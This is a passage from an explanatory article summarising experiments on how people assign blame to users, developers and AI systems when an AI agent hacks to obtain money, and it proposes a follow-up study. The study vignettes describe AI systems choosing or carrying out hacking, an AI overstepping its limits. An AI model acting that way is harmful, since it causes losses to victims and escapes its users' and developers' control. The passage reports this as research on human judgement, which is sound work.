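Participants gave more of the blame to whoever chose the harmful method, but they gave a human 20 points more than an AI for the same choice. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI system as less free to refuse an instruction.

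Adding other parties changed the ratings too. In one story, a developer had skipped its security tests, and participants rated it about as much a cause of the losses as the AI that did the hacking. Including the developer lowered the ratings for the user, even though the user in this story had also left the system unsupervised, but hardly changed those for the AI. The developer's own ratings were about the same whether it had skipped the tests or had run them and ignored the results.

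The last experiment split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the model's at 70 and the user's at 28. The user's rating was 50 when the story described a single AI system, although the user did the same thing in both stories. Different participants read each version, and those who read the split version were several years older on average, so the description may not account for the whole difference.

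These ratings show how people assign blame, but they can't settle how people should assign it or whether an AI system can deserve it. The 74 points of blame for an AI that chose to hack suggest that a defence based on the agent's autonomy might persuade a jury, so California's ban on that defence may have a practical effect. If naming more components does lower the blame for the user, an incident report could shift its readers' judgement just by describing the agent in more detail.

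None of the five experiments tested a case like the lost invoices. Their AI systems chose or carried out an obvious crime, and every participant knew what each party had done. To find out how people judge an agent that trusted a false description, researchers could give the false, vague and accurate versions to three separate groups and ask each group to rate how responsible the billing service, the developer, the firm, the designer and the agent are.
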